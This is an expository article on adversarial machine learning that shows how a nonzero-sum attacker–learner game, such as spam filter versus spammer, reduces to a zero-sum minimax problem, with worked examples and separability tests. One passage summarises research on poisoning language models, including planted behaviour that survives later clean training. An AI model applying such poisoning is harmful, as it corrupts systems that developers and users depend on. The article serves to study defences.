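# Reducing a Nonzero-Sum Attacker–Learner Game to a Zero-Sum Minimax Problem

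## The learner, the attacker and the terms of the game

An attacker–learner game is a mathematical model of machine learning with an opponent. The learner fits a model to data. The attacker can alter the data to make the model do badly, but each alteration takes money or effort, or risks discovery. Only the attacker bears these burdens, so one player's loss is not exactly the other's gain, and such games are generally hard to solve. Under certain conditions, however, the game has the same solutions as a simpler one with a single objective, which the learner tries to minimize and the attacker tries to maximize. Reducing the first game to the second means replacing it with the simpler game and showing that the solutions stay the same.

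Spam filtering is the standard example. A spam filter learns from past mail which words point to spam, and spammers write much of that mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker sends the organisation messages filled with ordinary words, up to an entire English dictionary. These messages are correctly labelled as spam, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and starts to filter out legitimate mail. With 10,000 training messages, 101 attack messages (about 1%) made the filter useless to most users.

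The attack used few messages, but they contained many words. With 204 messages, one version had 6.4 times as many words as all the original training mail combined, and that much text is easier to notice. A sensible attacker weighs such drawbacks against the damage the attack would do.

### Poisoning and evasion

In the terminology of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the attack on SpamBayes is data poisoning, because the attacker inserts or modifies training samples and so changes the model itself. In an evasion attack, the model is already trained and the attacker changes only the inputs it classifies. For example, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) added to each spam message a single word that is common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. The filter's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, and the share of spam that got through rose from 19%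 to 50%.

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, considered poisoning the harder of the two because it often requires special access to the training data. Attackers need such access less often with language models, which learn from public web text that anyone can add to. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number an attacker must plant therefore hardly grows with model size. According to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic poisoned 0.1% of a model's initial training text and found that the planted behaviour could survive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on clean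 data.

The same notation covers both kinds of attack, but the loss can mean different things. In evasion, it is the model's error on altered inputs. In poisoning, it is usually the error on the altered training set, which is what a training algorithm minimises, but it could instead be the filter's later error on clean mail. That later error depends only on the finished filter, so the attack can affect it only by changing which filter the learner picks. Anyone who defines a poisoning game has to say which of these losses they mean.

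### Two players, two objectives

The learner chooses model parameters θ, and the attacker chooses a data modification a. These choices determine the learner's loss R(θ, a). The modification also has an attack cost C(a) for the attacker, which is zero if there is no attack. The learner wants to minimize R(θ, a), while the attacker wants to maximize R(θ, a) − C(a).

An invented example with two choices on each side shows how this works. The learner can set the filter's parameters to classify mail by wording alone (the narrow filter) or by wording and sender together (the broad filter). The broad filter is a little worse on ordinary spam but harder to fool. The attacker can send spam as it is or disguise it with innocent words. R is the number of spam messages, out of every hundred, that get through. The attacker gains 1 for each delivered message and loses 2 for using the disguise. Each cell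 lists the learner's loss, then the attacker's payoff.

| | No disguise | Disguise (cost 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 2, 2 | 12, 10 |
| Broad filter | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |

A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero, as in two-person poker, where one player wins whatever the other loses. The payoffs in the left column of the table add up to zero, but those in the right column do not. When the attacker disguises the mail and the learner uses the broad filter, the learner loses 8 but the attacker gains only 6, because the disguise takes 2 off the attacker's payoff. In general, the learner's payoff is −R and the attacker's is R − C(a), so the two add up to −C(a). This sum is zero only when the attack takes nothing off the attacker's payoff, so the game is nonzero-sum. However, the sum depends only on the attacker's action, not on θ.

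All of this assumes that both players know R, C and each other's options. Rios Insua and colleagues consider this doubtful in security, where opponents hide what they know and want. In practice, C is the learner's estimate of the attacker's expenses, and a wrong estimate can change the answer. In the same example, the answer changes when the price of the disguise goes up.

### Best responses, equilibria and saddle points

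A best response is a player's optimal choice given the other player's choice. Alpcan, Rubinstein and Leckie (2016), in *Large-Scale Strategic Games and Adversarial Machine Learning*, write it as any decision that minimises the player's own cost when everyone else's decisions are fixed. If the attacker disguises the mail, the learner's best response is the broad filter, because its cost is 8 rather than 12.

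A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices, each a best response to the other. In the table, the equilibrium is the broad filter with disguised mail, because the learner would do worse by switching to the narrow filter (12 instead of 8) and the attacker would do worse by dropping the disguise (4 instead of 6).

Suppose the disguise now takes 6 off the attacker's payoff, so that disguised mail earns 6 against the narrow filter and 2 against the broad one. The attacker still does better with the disguise against the narrow filter. The learner responds with the broad filter, the attacker drops the disguise, the learner returns to the narrow filter, and the cycle repeats, so no pair of single choices is an equilibrium. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, found a similar cycle in an experiment where a filter and a simulated spammer took turns. Innocent words that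 the spammer added soon became common in spam and no longer helped disguise it. When the spammer dropped them, they became innocent again, and the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels.

The small example has an equilibrium once the players can use mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over their choices. In this equilibrium, the learner uses the narrow filter with probability 1/3 and the attacker disguises the mail with probability 1/3. Either filter then lets through 5⅓ messages on average, and either kind of mail earns the attacker 3⅓, so neither player can gain by changing their probabilities. *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) states Nash's theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies. In its basic form, the theorem covers games with finitely many choices, but model parameters usually have infinitely many possible values.

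The reduced game is a zero-sum game whose only objective is the attacker's payoff, K(θ, a) = R(θ, a) − C(a), which the learner minimises and the attacker maximises. With C(a) at its original value of 2 for disguised mail, the narrow filter gives K = 2 for plain mail and 10 for disguised mail, while the broad filter gives 4 and 6. The minimax is the smallest worst case the learner can arrange. The worst case is 10 for the narrow filter and 6 for the broad one, so the minimax is 6. The maximin is the most the attacker can guarantee. Plain mail guarantees 2 and disguised mail guarantees 6, so the maximin is also 6. A saddle point is a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, and there the minimax and maximin are equal. In this game it is the broad filter with disguised mail, and the value V, which is K at the saddle point, is 6.

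When the disguise costs 6, the minimax over single choices is 4 and the maximin is 2. Under mixed strategies both equal 3⅓, and the probabilities are again 1/3 on each side. At both disguise costs, the reduced game has the same equilibrium as the original, because subtracting a cost that does not depend on θ does not change which θ is best.

### Why a zero-sum form is worth having

The most obvious benefit of the reduction is that it replaces two objective functions with one. Much existing theory and software applies to minimising the maximum of a single function.

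Players in a zero-sum game also don't have to agree on which equilibrium to play, as they may in other games. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road, for example, are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if one follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) warn in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* that if the players in adversarial learning follow different equilibria, the result can be arbitrarily bad for either of them. They therefore look for conditions under which only one equilibrium exists. Having several equilibria does no harm in a zero-sum game, because they all have the same value and the learner's strategy from one combined with the attacker's strategy from another is also an equilibrium.

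A finite zero-sum game is also much easier to solve than a general two-player game, because linear programming finds an equilibrium efficiently. Dalvi and colleagues gave up on computing equilibria because the number of strategies in their game was doubly exponential in the number of features, and the best algorithms they knew for general games took time exponential in the number of strategies.

### From spam filters to prediction games

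The paper by Dalvi and colleagues is the usual starting point of the field. Their spammer gained 20 for each spam message delivered and lost 1 for each word added, so it was never worth adding more than 20 words to a message. On a collection with 481 spam messages, an ordinary filter missed 94 before the spammer reacted and all 481 afterwards. A filter that anticipated the spammer's best move missed 93. The game was nonzero-sum because only the spammer lost by adding words and only the filter lost by blocking legitimate mail. But the spammer could not alter legitimate mail, so each of these terms depended on only one player's choice, as the reduction requires.

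Much other work that decade made the attacker purely hostile. Brückner and colleagues trace these worst-case models from Lanckriet's in 2002, through El Ghaoui's, to Globerson and Roweis's in 2006. Lanckriet's model minimised the greatest possible probability of error given the mean and spread of each class. El Ghaoui's allowed data points to lie anywhere within fixed intervals, and Globerson and Roweis's allowed the attacker to delete input features. Attacks in such models typically carry no penalty up to a limit and are impossible beyond it, so the game is zero-sum from the start.

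Preparing for the largest possible R can make the learner too pessimistic. Suppose the disguise in the example costs 11. No attacker will use it, and the learner does best with the narrow filter, at a loss of 2. A learner who prepares for the largest possible R still picks the broad filter and loses 4. Kantarcioglu and Xi criticize minimax solutions for this pessimism in *Adversarial Data Mining*, and one of their examples shows how much attack costs can matter. They compared three attributes that a classifier might use to tell attacks from legitimate objects. The attribute that initially separated the classes best cost nothing to disguise, and at equilibrium it had the highest error rate, 23%. An attribute with a moderate disguise cost had the lowest, 13%. The third had the highest disguise cost but separated the classes least well, and its error rate was 16%.

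Brückner and Scheffer introduced nonzero-sum prediction games, in which each player has its own cost function, in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009). In the fuller 2012 version, the attacker's costs include a charge for transforming the data, much like C here, which the learner does not bear. That version also gives new conditions for a unique equilibrium, because Kanzow had found a flaw in the proof of the 2009 uniqueness theorem.

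Researchers are still working on both kinds of model. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) cites both nonzero-sum and minimax treatments, and *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) deals with games in which one player commits first.

### The questions to answer, in order

Anyone replacing an attacker–learner game with a minimax problem, or checking someone else's replacement, has to settle the following questions.

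1. What can each player choose, and what are R and C? The two must be in the same units, or R − C has no meaning.
2. Is the attacker's payoff really R − C? If it contains other terms, does each of them depend on θ alone or on a alone?
3. Does each player choose without seeing the other's choice? Spammers who can test their mail against a published filter before sending it are playing a different game.
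4. Does K have a saddle point, in single choices or only in mixed strategies, and which algorithm will find it?
5. What does the saddle point promise about R, the loss the learner actually suffers? In the table V is 6, but the learner loses 8.
6. If the reduction fails at one of these points, which other model fits the case?

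## Turning two objectives into one

In the spam example, the original game and the reduced game had the same equilibrium at both prices of the disguise. The same is true for any losses and any attack costs, as long as the cost of an attack does not depend on θ. The reduction only subtracts C(a) from the learner's objective. The learner then minimizes the same function that the attacker already maximizes, K(θ, a) = R(θ, a) − C(a). It is as if the attacker paid its costs to the learner instead of to outsiders, so one player's loss is exactly the other's gain.

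Whenever an attack costs something, the learner's loss is smaller in the reduced game than in the original game. The proof has to show that the learner makes the same choices in both games.

### The proof

Suppose the attacker has chosen a modification a, and the learner is comparing two parameter settings, θ and θ′. In the reduced game, the difference between them is

K(θ, a) − K(θ′, a) = [R(θ, a) − C(a)] − [R(θ′, a) − C(a)] = R(θ, a) − R(θ′, a).

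The cost cancels because it is the same for both settings. The setting with the smaller R also has the smaller K, by the same margin, so the learner's best responses to a are the same in both games. The attacker's best responses are also the same because its objective has not changed. The two games therefore have the same Nash equilibria.

Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, illustrates the idea with money. Suppose player 1 receives an extra 10 dollars whenever player 2 plays a certain strategy. Player 1 cannot control which strategy player 2 plays, so player 1's best responses stay the same.

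The cancellation fails if C depends on θ, for example because a stricter filter raises C for the same disguise. The options available to each player must also not depend on what the other does. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Design Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines*, check this before they merge the two objectives. Their limits on the attacker's changes do not involve the learner's parameters, and vice versa.

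Finally, each player must choose without seeing the other's choice. If the attacker sees θ first, changing θ may change a, and the two costs in the calculation may no longer be equal. In the model of *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), a defender who commits to a mixed strategy first does at least as well as at a Nash equilibrium. Any advantage disappears when attacks cost nothing and the defender's loss is a fixed multiple of the attacker's gain.

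### Mixed strategies

Many of these games have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies, so the proof has to cover them as well. Let the learner draw θ from a probability distribution p, and let the attacker independently draw a from a distribution q. Taking expectations gives

E[K(θ, a)] = E[R(θ, a)] − E[C(a)].

The expected cost E[C(a)] depends only on q, so if the learner switches from p to another distribution while q stays the same, expected K and expected R change by the same amount. The argument for single choices therefore also applies to distributions.

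Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*, prove this for games with finitely many choices. Other authors usually state the result without proof, and Heyman and Gupta could not find one in the literature. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games*, also cover infinite sets of choices, such as model parameters. They call a game passive if no player's own strategy affects that player's payoff. Adding a passive game to another game does not change the other game's best responses or Nash equilibria. With infinitely many choices, the expected cost must also be finite, which is guaranteed if no attack costs more than some fixed amount.

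The idea is much older than adversarial learning. As Heyman and Gupta recount, Moulin and Vial characterised in 1978 the two-player games that are equivalent to a zero-sum game. Around the same time, Isaacson and Millham studied "row-constant" games. In these, one player chooses a row of the payoff table and the other a column, and the two payoffs have the same sum in every cell of a given row. An attacker–learner game is row-constant if the attacker chooses the row, because the payoffs add up to −C(a) whatever θ is. Isaacson and Millham showed that solving the zero-sum game made from the row player's payoffs, which here are the values of K, gives the equilibria of the original game.

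### A worked example

Suppose the learner can choose between two parameter settings, θ1 and θ2, and the attacker can either attack at a cost of 3 or do nothing. θ1 works better on clean data and θ2 works better under attack. Each cell lists the learner's loss R, then the attacker's payoff R − C.

| | No attack | Attack (cost 3) |
|---|---|---|
| θ1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 5, 2 |
| θ2 | 2.5, 2.5 | 4, 1 |

The reduced game keeps only the second number in each cell, so K is 0.5 and 2 in the first row, and 2.5 and 1 in the second.

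No pair of single choices is an equilibrium. If the learner chooses θ1, the attacker prefers to attack, for a payoff of 2 rather than 0.5. The learner then prefers θ2, for a loss of 4 rather than 5. Against θ2, the attacker prefers to do nothing, for a payoff of 2.5 rather than 1, and the learner then goes back to θ1.

To find the equilibrium in mixed strategies, let x be the probability that the learner uses θ1 and y the probability that the attacker attacks. Each player will randomize only if its two options are equally good. The attacker's expected payoff is

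- without an attack: 0.5x + 2.5(1 − x) = 2.5 − 2x
- with an attack: 2x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + x

These are equal at x = 1/2, where both are 1.5. The calculation is the same in both games because the attacker's objective is the same.

The learner's calculation differs. In the original game, its expected loss is

- with θ1: 0.5(1 − y) + 5y = 0.5 + 4.5y
- with θ2: 2.5(1 − y) + 4y = 2.5 + 1.5y

These are equal when y = 2/3, and both are then 3.5. In the reduced game, the corresponding figures are

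- with θ1: 0.5(1 − y) + 2y = 0.5 + 1.5y
- with θ2: 2.5(1 − y) + 1y = 2.5 − 1.5y

These are also equal when y = 2/3, but both are then 1.5. The reduction subtracts the expected attack cost, 3y, from both of the learner's figures, so they are still equal at the same y.

In both games, then, the learner uses θ1 with probability 1/2 and the attacker attacks with probability 2/3. The value V of the reduced game is 1.5, which is what the attacker earns on average, but the learner's actual average loss is 3.5. The difference of 2 is the expected attack cost, 2/3 × 3.

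### The attack cost is still there

Zhang and Zhu say that the learner can treat the attack cost as a constant, but the cost must stay in the minimax problem because it varies from one attack to another and affects which attack is best for the attacker. This is easy to miss because people commonly drop constants from a minimization, which here would mean solving the minimax problem for R. Zhang and Zhu instead keep the cost in K, where it is proportional to the number of data values the attacker changes. Their algorithm drops the term when it updates the learner's parameters and includes it when it updates the attack.

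Deleting the cost from the worked example changes the answer. The attacker would then maximize R, which is always larger with an attack (5 against 0.5 under θ1, and 4 against 2.5 under θ2), so it would attack every time. The learner would always use θ2, and the value would be 4. This is not an equilibrium of the original game, because an attacker facing θ2 earns 2.5 by doing nothing and only 1 by attacking.

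The equilibrium also depends on the size of the attack cost. If an attack costs c, with c between 1.5 and 4.5, the learner uses θ1 with probability (c − 1.5)/3, which is 1/6 when c = 2 and 5/6 when c = 4. The attacker attacks with probability 2/3 throughout this range. Each player's probabilities have to make the other player indifferent, so the learner's probabilities change with the attacker's costs. The attacker's probabilities stay the same because they depend on the learner's losses, which c does not affect.

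A learner who gets c wrong can suffer a higher loss. Suppose the learner believes an attack costs 4 and uses θ1 with probability 5/6, but the true cost is 3. The attacker then earns 1.83 on average by attacking and 0.83 by doing nothing. An optimal attacker will therefore always attack, and the learner's expected loss will be 4.83 instead of 3.5.

The attack cost can even determine which attack the learner should prepare for. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) studies a defender who sees n data points and must decide whether an attacker or a normal user produced them. The attacker chooses the probability distribution that generates the data, and some distributions have a higher cost than others. If all the costs are zero, this is a classical worst-case testing problem. If one distribution has a lower cost than all the others, the attacker's equilibrium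 strategy concentrates on it as n grows. If normal data are also different enough from anything the attacker can produce, the error shrinks at the same exponential rate as in a test against the lowest-cost distribution alone.

Computing the equilibrium therefore requires an estimate of C. Yasodharan and Loiseau think such an estimate is possible "at least to some extent" in applications such as detecting altered images or faked biometric data.

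### Costs that only the learner bears

The learner's objective may also include penalties that the attacker's does not. Many training methods add a regularizer, which penalizes large parameter values to keep the model from fitting the training data too closely. Another example is the penalty for blocking legitimate mail in the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues. If ψ(θ) denotes the sum of these penalties, the learner minimizes R(θ, a) + ψ(θ), while the attacker still maximizes R(θ, a) − C(a).

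The remedy is the mirror image of the first step: add ψ(θ) to the attacker's objective. For any given θ, this raises the attacker's payoff from every modification by the same amount, so its best responses do not change. Both players now face

K(θ, a) = R(θ, a) + ψ(θ) − C(a).

In this version of the game, the attacker's objective includes the learner's regularizer. No real attacker cares about the regularizer, but including it makes no difference because the attacker cannot influence it. Zhang and Zhu include it from the start.

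In the worked example, suppose θ2 also blocks some legitimate mail, which adds 0.5 to the learner's loss whether or not there is an attack. K for θ2 becomes 3 without an attack and 1.5 with one. The learner still uses θ1 with probability 1/2, but the attacker now attacks with probability 5/6. The new value, 1.75, is neither player's real payoff, since the attacker earns 1.5 and the learner loses 4.25.

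False alarms are the usual reason for this step in work on detecting intruders. *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2012) considers a defender who must tell spies from spammers. The defender counts an intruder's attacks on a file server and classifies the intruder as a spy if the count reaches a threshold. A spy gains from each attack but pays a penalty if caught. Spammers attack the file server only occasionally, at a rate that does not depend on the defender's choices, so the expected cost of mistaking one for a spy depends only on the threshold. Without this cost, the game between the defender and the spy would be zero-sum. The paper mentions two names for such games, "almost zero-sum" and "quasi zero-sum".

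Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) study a more general version in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, allowing any classifier and any finite set of attacks. They again add the false-alarm cost to the attacker's side to obtain a zero-sum game with the same best responses. They also point out that an attack's harm to the defender may differ from its reward to the attacker. In their model, both amounts depend only on the attack, because the attacker keeps the reward even if the defender detects it. Replacing the harm with the reward in the defender's objective therefore changes the defender's payoff but not its best choice of classifier. This is the same step as subtracting C(a) from the learner's objective, applied to a different quantity.

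*Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (Wu and Amin, 2018) uses both steps at once. A defender pays to secure facilities such as road links, and an attacker pays to target one of them. In the zero-sum version, each player's objective counts the other's spending as a gain. The equilibrium has a simple form when securing a facility is cheap enough. Suppose there is one facility, losing it would do damage of 10, an attack costs 4, and protection costs 2. The defender protects the facility with probability (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6, and the attacker targets it with probability 2/10 = 0.2. As in the worked example, each player's probability depends on the other player's cost.

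Both steps also apply to the game of Yasodharan and Loiseau, since its false-alarm term depends only on the defender's decision rule and its attack cost only on the attacker's distribution. Their claim that their game, being nonzero-sum, inherits none of the nice properties of zero-sum games is too strong. In their experiments, they compute equilibria by solving linear programs for "the zero-sum equivalent game", after reducing the attacker's options to 100 and limiting the defender to simple threshold rules. The full game is hard to solve because both players have infinitely many strategies, and a zero-sum game of that size can be hard to solve too.

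### What the two games have in common

Correlated equilibria and regret also carry over, along with best responses and Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends a choice to each player, as a traffic light does to drivers, and no player gains by disobeying. In a repeated game, a player's regret is how much worse it did than if it had always made the best single choice against its opponent's actual moves.

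| Property | Same in both games? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Best responses | Yes | The change to a player's objective is the same for all of that player's options. |
| Nash equilibria | Yes | They consist of best responses. |
| Correlated equilibria | Yes | After any recommendation, the expected attack cost is the same whether or not the learner obeys. |
| Regret | Yes | The total attack cost comes off both the learner's actual loss and the loss it compares this with. |
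| Payoff levels | No | The learner's loss in the reduced game leaves out the attack cost. |
| Worst-case guarantees | No | A costly attack can make R large while K stays small. |
| Total welfare | No | The payoffs in the reduced game always add up to zero. |

For example, suppose the attacker attacks twice and the learner uses θ1 both times. The learner loses 10 but would have lost 8 with θ2, so its regret is 2. In the reduced game, these losses are 4 and 2, so the regret is again 2. A learning algorithm that keeps regret low in one game therefore also keeps it low in the other. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) describes two games as effectively the same when every change of strategy brings the same gain or loss in both, even if their payoffs differ.

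When there are several equilibria, K is the same at all of them, but the learner's real loss can differ. For example, a learner might have only one possible model, whose loss is 1 without an attack and 4 with an attack that costs 3. The attacker earns 1 either way, so attacking and not attacking are both equilibria with K equal to 1, but the learner loses 4 if attacked and 1 if not. Dritsoula and colleagues found the opposite in their 2016 game, where only the defender had a separate cost. The defender's payoff was the same in every equilibrium, but the attacker's could vary. If both players have separate costs, both payoffs can vary.

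Worst-case guarantees change for a similar reason. In the worked example, a learner who uses each setting half the time keeps expected K at 1.5 whatever the attacker does, but the learner's expected loss is 4.5 if the attacker always attacks.

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) shows that terms in a player's payoff that the player cannot influence have no effect on equilibria but can affect whether an outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Every outcome of the reduced game is Pareto optimal, since one player can gain only at the other's expense. The equilibrium of the original game is not Pareto optimal. The learner loses 3.5 and the attacker earns 1.5, but if the learner used θ2 and the attacker did nothing, the learner would lose only 2.5 and the attacker would earn 2.5. Both would be better off because nothing would be spent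 on attacks. That outcome is not an equilibrium, though, because a learner who expects no attack will switch to θ1.

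## Testing whether the two objectives can be merged

The basic reduction works when the learner and the attacker count the same quantity R in the same units, but often they do not. For example, a spam message that gets through might cost a company three dollars in staff time and earn the spammer one dollar. The game can still have a zero-sum form, which we can find with a short calculation on the two objectives.

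Let L(θ, a) be everything the learner wants to minimize, and U(θ, a) everything the attacker wants to maximize. The game has a zero-sum form if there are positive numbers α and β such that

αL(θ, a) − βU(θ, a) = f(θ) + g(a).

In other words, the left side must be separable: a sum of one function of θ alone and one function of a alone. Rearranging gives the objective of the reduced game in two forms:

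K(θ, a) = αL(θ, a) − g(a) = βU(θ, a) + f(θ).

The basic proof still applies because the learner cannot influence g(a), the attacker cannot influence f(θ), and α and β are positive. Subtracting the attack cost and adding the learner's own penalties is the special case α = β = 1, with f = ψ and g = C.

Only the ratio γ = β/α matters, since doubling both α and β just doubles K. We can therefore set α = 1 and look for a single γ that makes L − γU separable.

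Published models need this freedom. Dritsoula and colleagues model a defender who faces an attacker with probability p and an ordinary user otherwise, so the attacker's payoff is multiplied by p in the defender's expected loss. They divide the defender's payoff by p, which has the same effect as setting γ = p. They also assume that detection lowers the attacker's payoff by exactly as much as it raises the defender's, and describe this assumption as technically important. The general condition does not require the two amounts to be equal. If detection lowers the attacker's payoff by 10 and raises the defender's by 4, γ = 0.4 works in their scaled game, because every other term depends on only one player's choice.

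### Finding the ratio in a finite game

In a game with finitely many choices, pick any two parameter settings θ and θ′ and any two modifications a and a′. They mark out a 2×2 block of the payoff table. The cross difference of a function D on that block is

D(θ, a) − D(θ′, a) − D(θ, a′) + D(θ′, a′).

A term that depends on one player's choice alone appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so a separable function has a cross difference of zero in every block. The converse also holds. Choose a reference setting θ₀ and a reference modification a₀, such as no attack. If all the cross differences are zero, then

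D(θ, a) = D(θ, a₀) + D(θ₀, a) − D(θ₀, a₀),

which is separable. This formula also supplies f and g, and it shows that checking the blocks that contain θ₀ and a₀ is enough.

We can find γ by computing the cross differences of L and U separately. L − γU passes if there is a single positive γ for which L's cross difference equals γ times U's in every block.

For example, suppose a spammer can send plain mail, disguise it lightly at a cost of 2, or disguise it heavily at a cost of 5. Out of every hundred messages, the narrow filter lets through 2 if they are plain, 5 if lightly disguised and 11 if heavily disguised. The broad filter lets through 3, 4 and 6. Each delivered message adds 3 to the learner's loss and 1 to the spammer's payoff. The broad filter also costs the learner 3 more to run than the narrow one. Each cell lists the learner's loss, then the spammer's payoff.

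| | Plain | Light disguise | Heavy disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 6, 2 | 15, 3 | 33, 6 |
| Broad filter | 12, 3 | 15, 2 | 21, 1 |

The test fails with α = β = 1. L − U is 4 and 12 in the first two cells of the top row, and 9 and 13 in the cells below them, so the cross difference is 4 − 9 − 12 + 13 = −4 rather than 0. The cross differences of L and U, computed separately, show which ratio α/β to use instead.

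| Block | L | U | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and light | 6 − 12 − 15 + 15 = −6 | 2 − 3 − 3 + 2 = −2 | 3 |
| Plain and heavy | 6 − 12 − 33 + 21 = −18 | 2 − 3 − 6 + 1 = −6 | 3 |

So γ = 3. L − 3U is 0, 6 and 15 in the top row and 3, 9 and 18 in the bottom row. That makes f the broad filter's running cost of 3, and g three times the cost of the disguise. Subtracting g from L gives K:

| | Plain | Light disguise | Heavy disguise |
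|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Broad filter | 12 | 9 | 6 |

At equilibrium the learner uses the narrow filter with probability 1/3, and the spammer sends plain mail with probability 2/3 and heavily disguised mail with probability 1/3.

Forgetting to rescale gives a plausible but wrong answer. Subtracting the disguise costs of 2 and 5 directly from L produces a table with a saddle point at the broad filter and heavy disguise. This is not an equilibrium of the original game, because against the broad filter a spammer earns 3 with plain mail and only 1 with heavy disguise.

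### A game that fails for every ratio

Now suppose that heavily disguised mail also needs a new sender address to get past the broad filter, which lowers the spammer's payoff in that cell alone from 1 to −2. In the plain and heavy block, U's cross difference becomes 2 − 3 − 6 − 2 = −9, and the ratio becomes 18/9 = 2. The plain and light block still requires a ratio of 3. No γ satisfies both, so the test fails.

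A 2×2 game has only one block, so it passes whenever the two cross differences have the same sign. The result for such a small game is a poor guide to whether a larger model will pass.

A simpler case arises when U or L is separable by itself, which can be checked before computing any ratio. If U is separable, the attacker's best modification is the same whatever the learner does, and the learner only has to respond to it. If L is separable, the learner has a best θ regardless of the attack. Heyman and Gupta check for this first in their algorithm, because such a game has an equilibrium in which each player makes a single choice and needs no reduction.

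As described above, the rest of their algorithm computes γ from one suitable comparison, forms the combined table, tests whether it is separable, and builds the zero-sum game if it is. They illustrate it on a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors. When both players choose rock, one gets −1 and the other 9, and the sum of the payoffs varies across outcomes. A single block gives γ = 2. Adding twice one player's payoffs to the other's gives the rows (7, 25, 9), (1, 19, 3) and (8, 26, 10). Any two of these rows differ by the same amount in every column, so the table is separable. In equilibrium, each player uses each move a third of the time, as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

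The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to mn, the number of cells in an m×n table. Heyman and Gupta compare this with two earlier tests, whose running times grow with m²n and m³n³. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, the three expressions equal a million, a billion and a billion billion. On an ordinary desktop computer, their program took an average of 3.6 seconds to convert a 10,000 by 10,000 game.

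### Continuous parameters and continuous attacks

Model parameters usually vary continuously, so there is no table to check. If L and U are smooth, the mixed derivative replaces the cross difference. When θ and a each range over an interval, a twice continuously differentiable function D is separable exactly when ∂²D/∂θ∂a = 0 everywhere. With many parameters and data values, the mixed derivative must be zero everywhere for each pairing of a parameter with a data value.

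Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove this test for α = β = 1 and apply it to a contest in which two players spend resources to win a prize. Each player's payoff is the prize times the probability of winning, minus that player's spending. The two probabilities add up to one, so the payoffs add up to the prize minus both players' spending. Each spending term depends on only one player's choice, so the mixed derivative of the sum is zero.

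Rescaling can make it possible to merge the objectives even in some games where the attack cost depends on θ. Suppose the learner estimates a true value x from a report x + a, where a is the attacker's shift, and the learner's loss is (θ − x − a)². The attacker gains the same amount, minus a cost of ka² for the shift and a cost of c(θ − x − a)² from an outlier detector that flags reports far from the estimate. The mixed derivative is −2 for L and −2(1 − c) for U. If c is 0.5, then γ = 2 and K = (θ − x − a)² − 2ka². If c is greater than 1, the ratio of the mixed derivatives is negative, and the test fails because the attacker, like the learner, wants the estimate to be close to the report.

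The derivative test is misleading for losses that jump, such as the number of misclassified messages. The derivative of such a loss is zero almost everywhere, so automatic differentiation software would report a pass for any game built from it. Hwang and Rey-Bellet offer an integral test that works for these losses too. It subtracts from D its average over θ and its average over a, then adds back the overall average of D. The result is zero if and only if D is separable (for continuous choices, up to exceptions too rare to affect an average).

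These averages may take too much compute for a large model. Drawing θ, θ′, a and a′ at random many times and computing the cross differences takes less. One mismatch larger than rounding error rules out that γ. Many matches support it but do not prove it, especially if a term matters only in a small region, such as near a detector's threshold.

### What a failed test leaves open

A positive affine transformation multiplies a player's payoff by a positive number and adds a term that depends only on the other player's choice. The test is whether such transformations can make the game zero-sum.

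Tewolde proves that only positive affine transformations preserve the Nash equilibria of every finite game. The theorem covers transformations that compute each new payoff from the old payoff and its cell in the table.

This is a statement about all games at once, and a particular game can be an exception. Heyman (2019) notes in *A Manifold of Polynomial Time Solvable Bimatrix Games* that even a nonlinear transformation may preserve the equilibria of a specific game.

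| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| θ1 | 4, 0 | 6, 3 |
| θ2 | 1, 0 | 5, 1 |

The cross difference is 2 for L and −2 for U, so no positive γ exists. But θ2 is always better for the learner and attacking is always better for the attacker, so a zero-sum game with K equal to 1 and 3 in the top row and 0 and 2 in the bottom row has the same best responses and the same single equilibrium. Although passing the test proves that the reduction is valid, a game that fails it may still have a valid reduction that positive affine transformations cannot produce.

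In *Strategically zero-sum games*, Moulin and Vial (1978) named the class of games that pass this test. They asked whether a mediator who coordinates the players' choices could improve on an equilibrium. They showed that, for a broad family of such schemes, the strategically zero-sum games are exactly those in which the mediator cannot improve on any completely mixed equilibrium, meaning one in which both players use all of their choices with positive probability.

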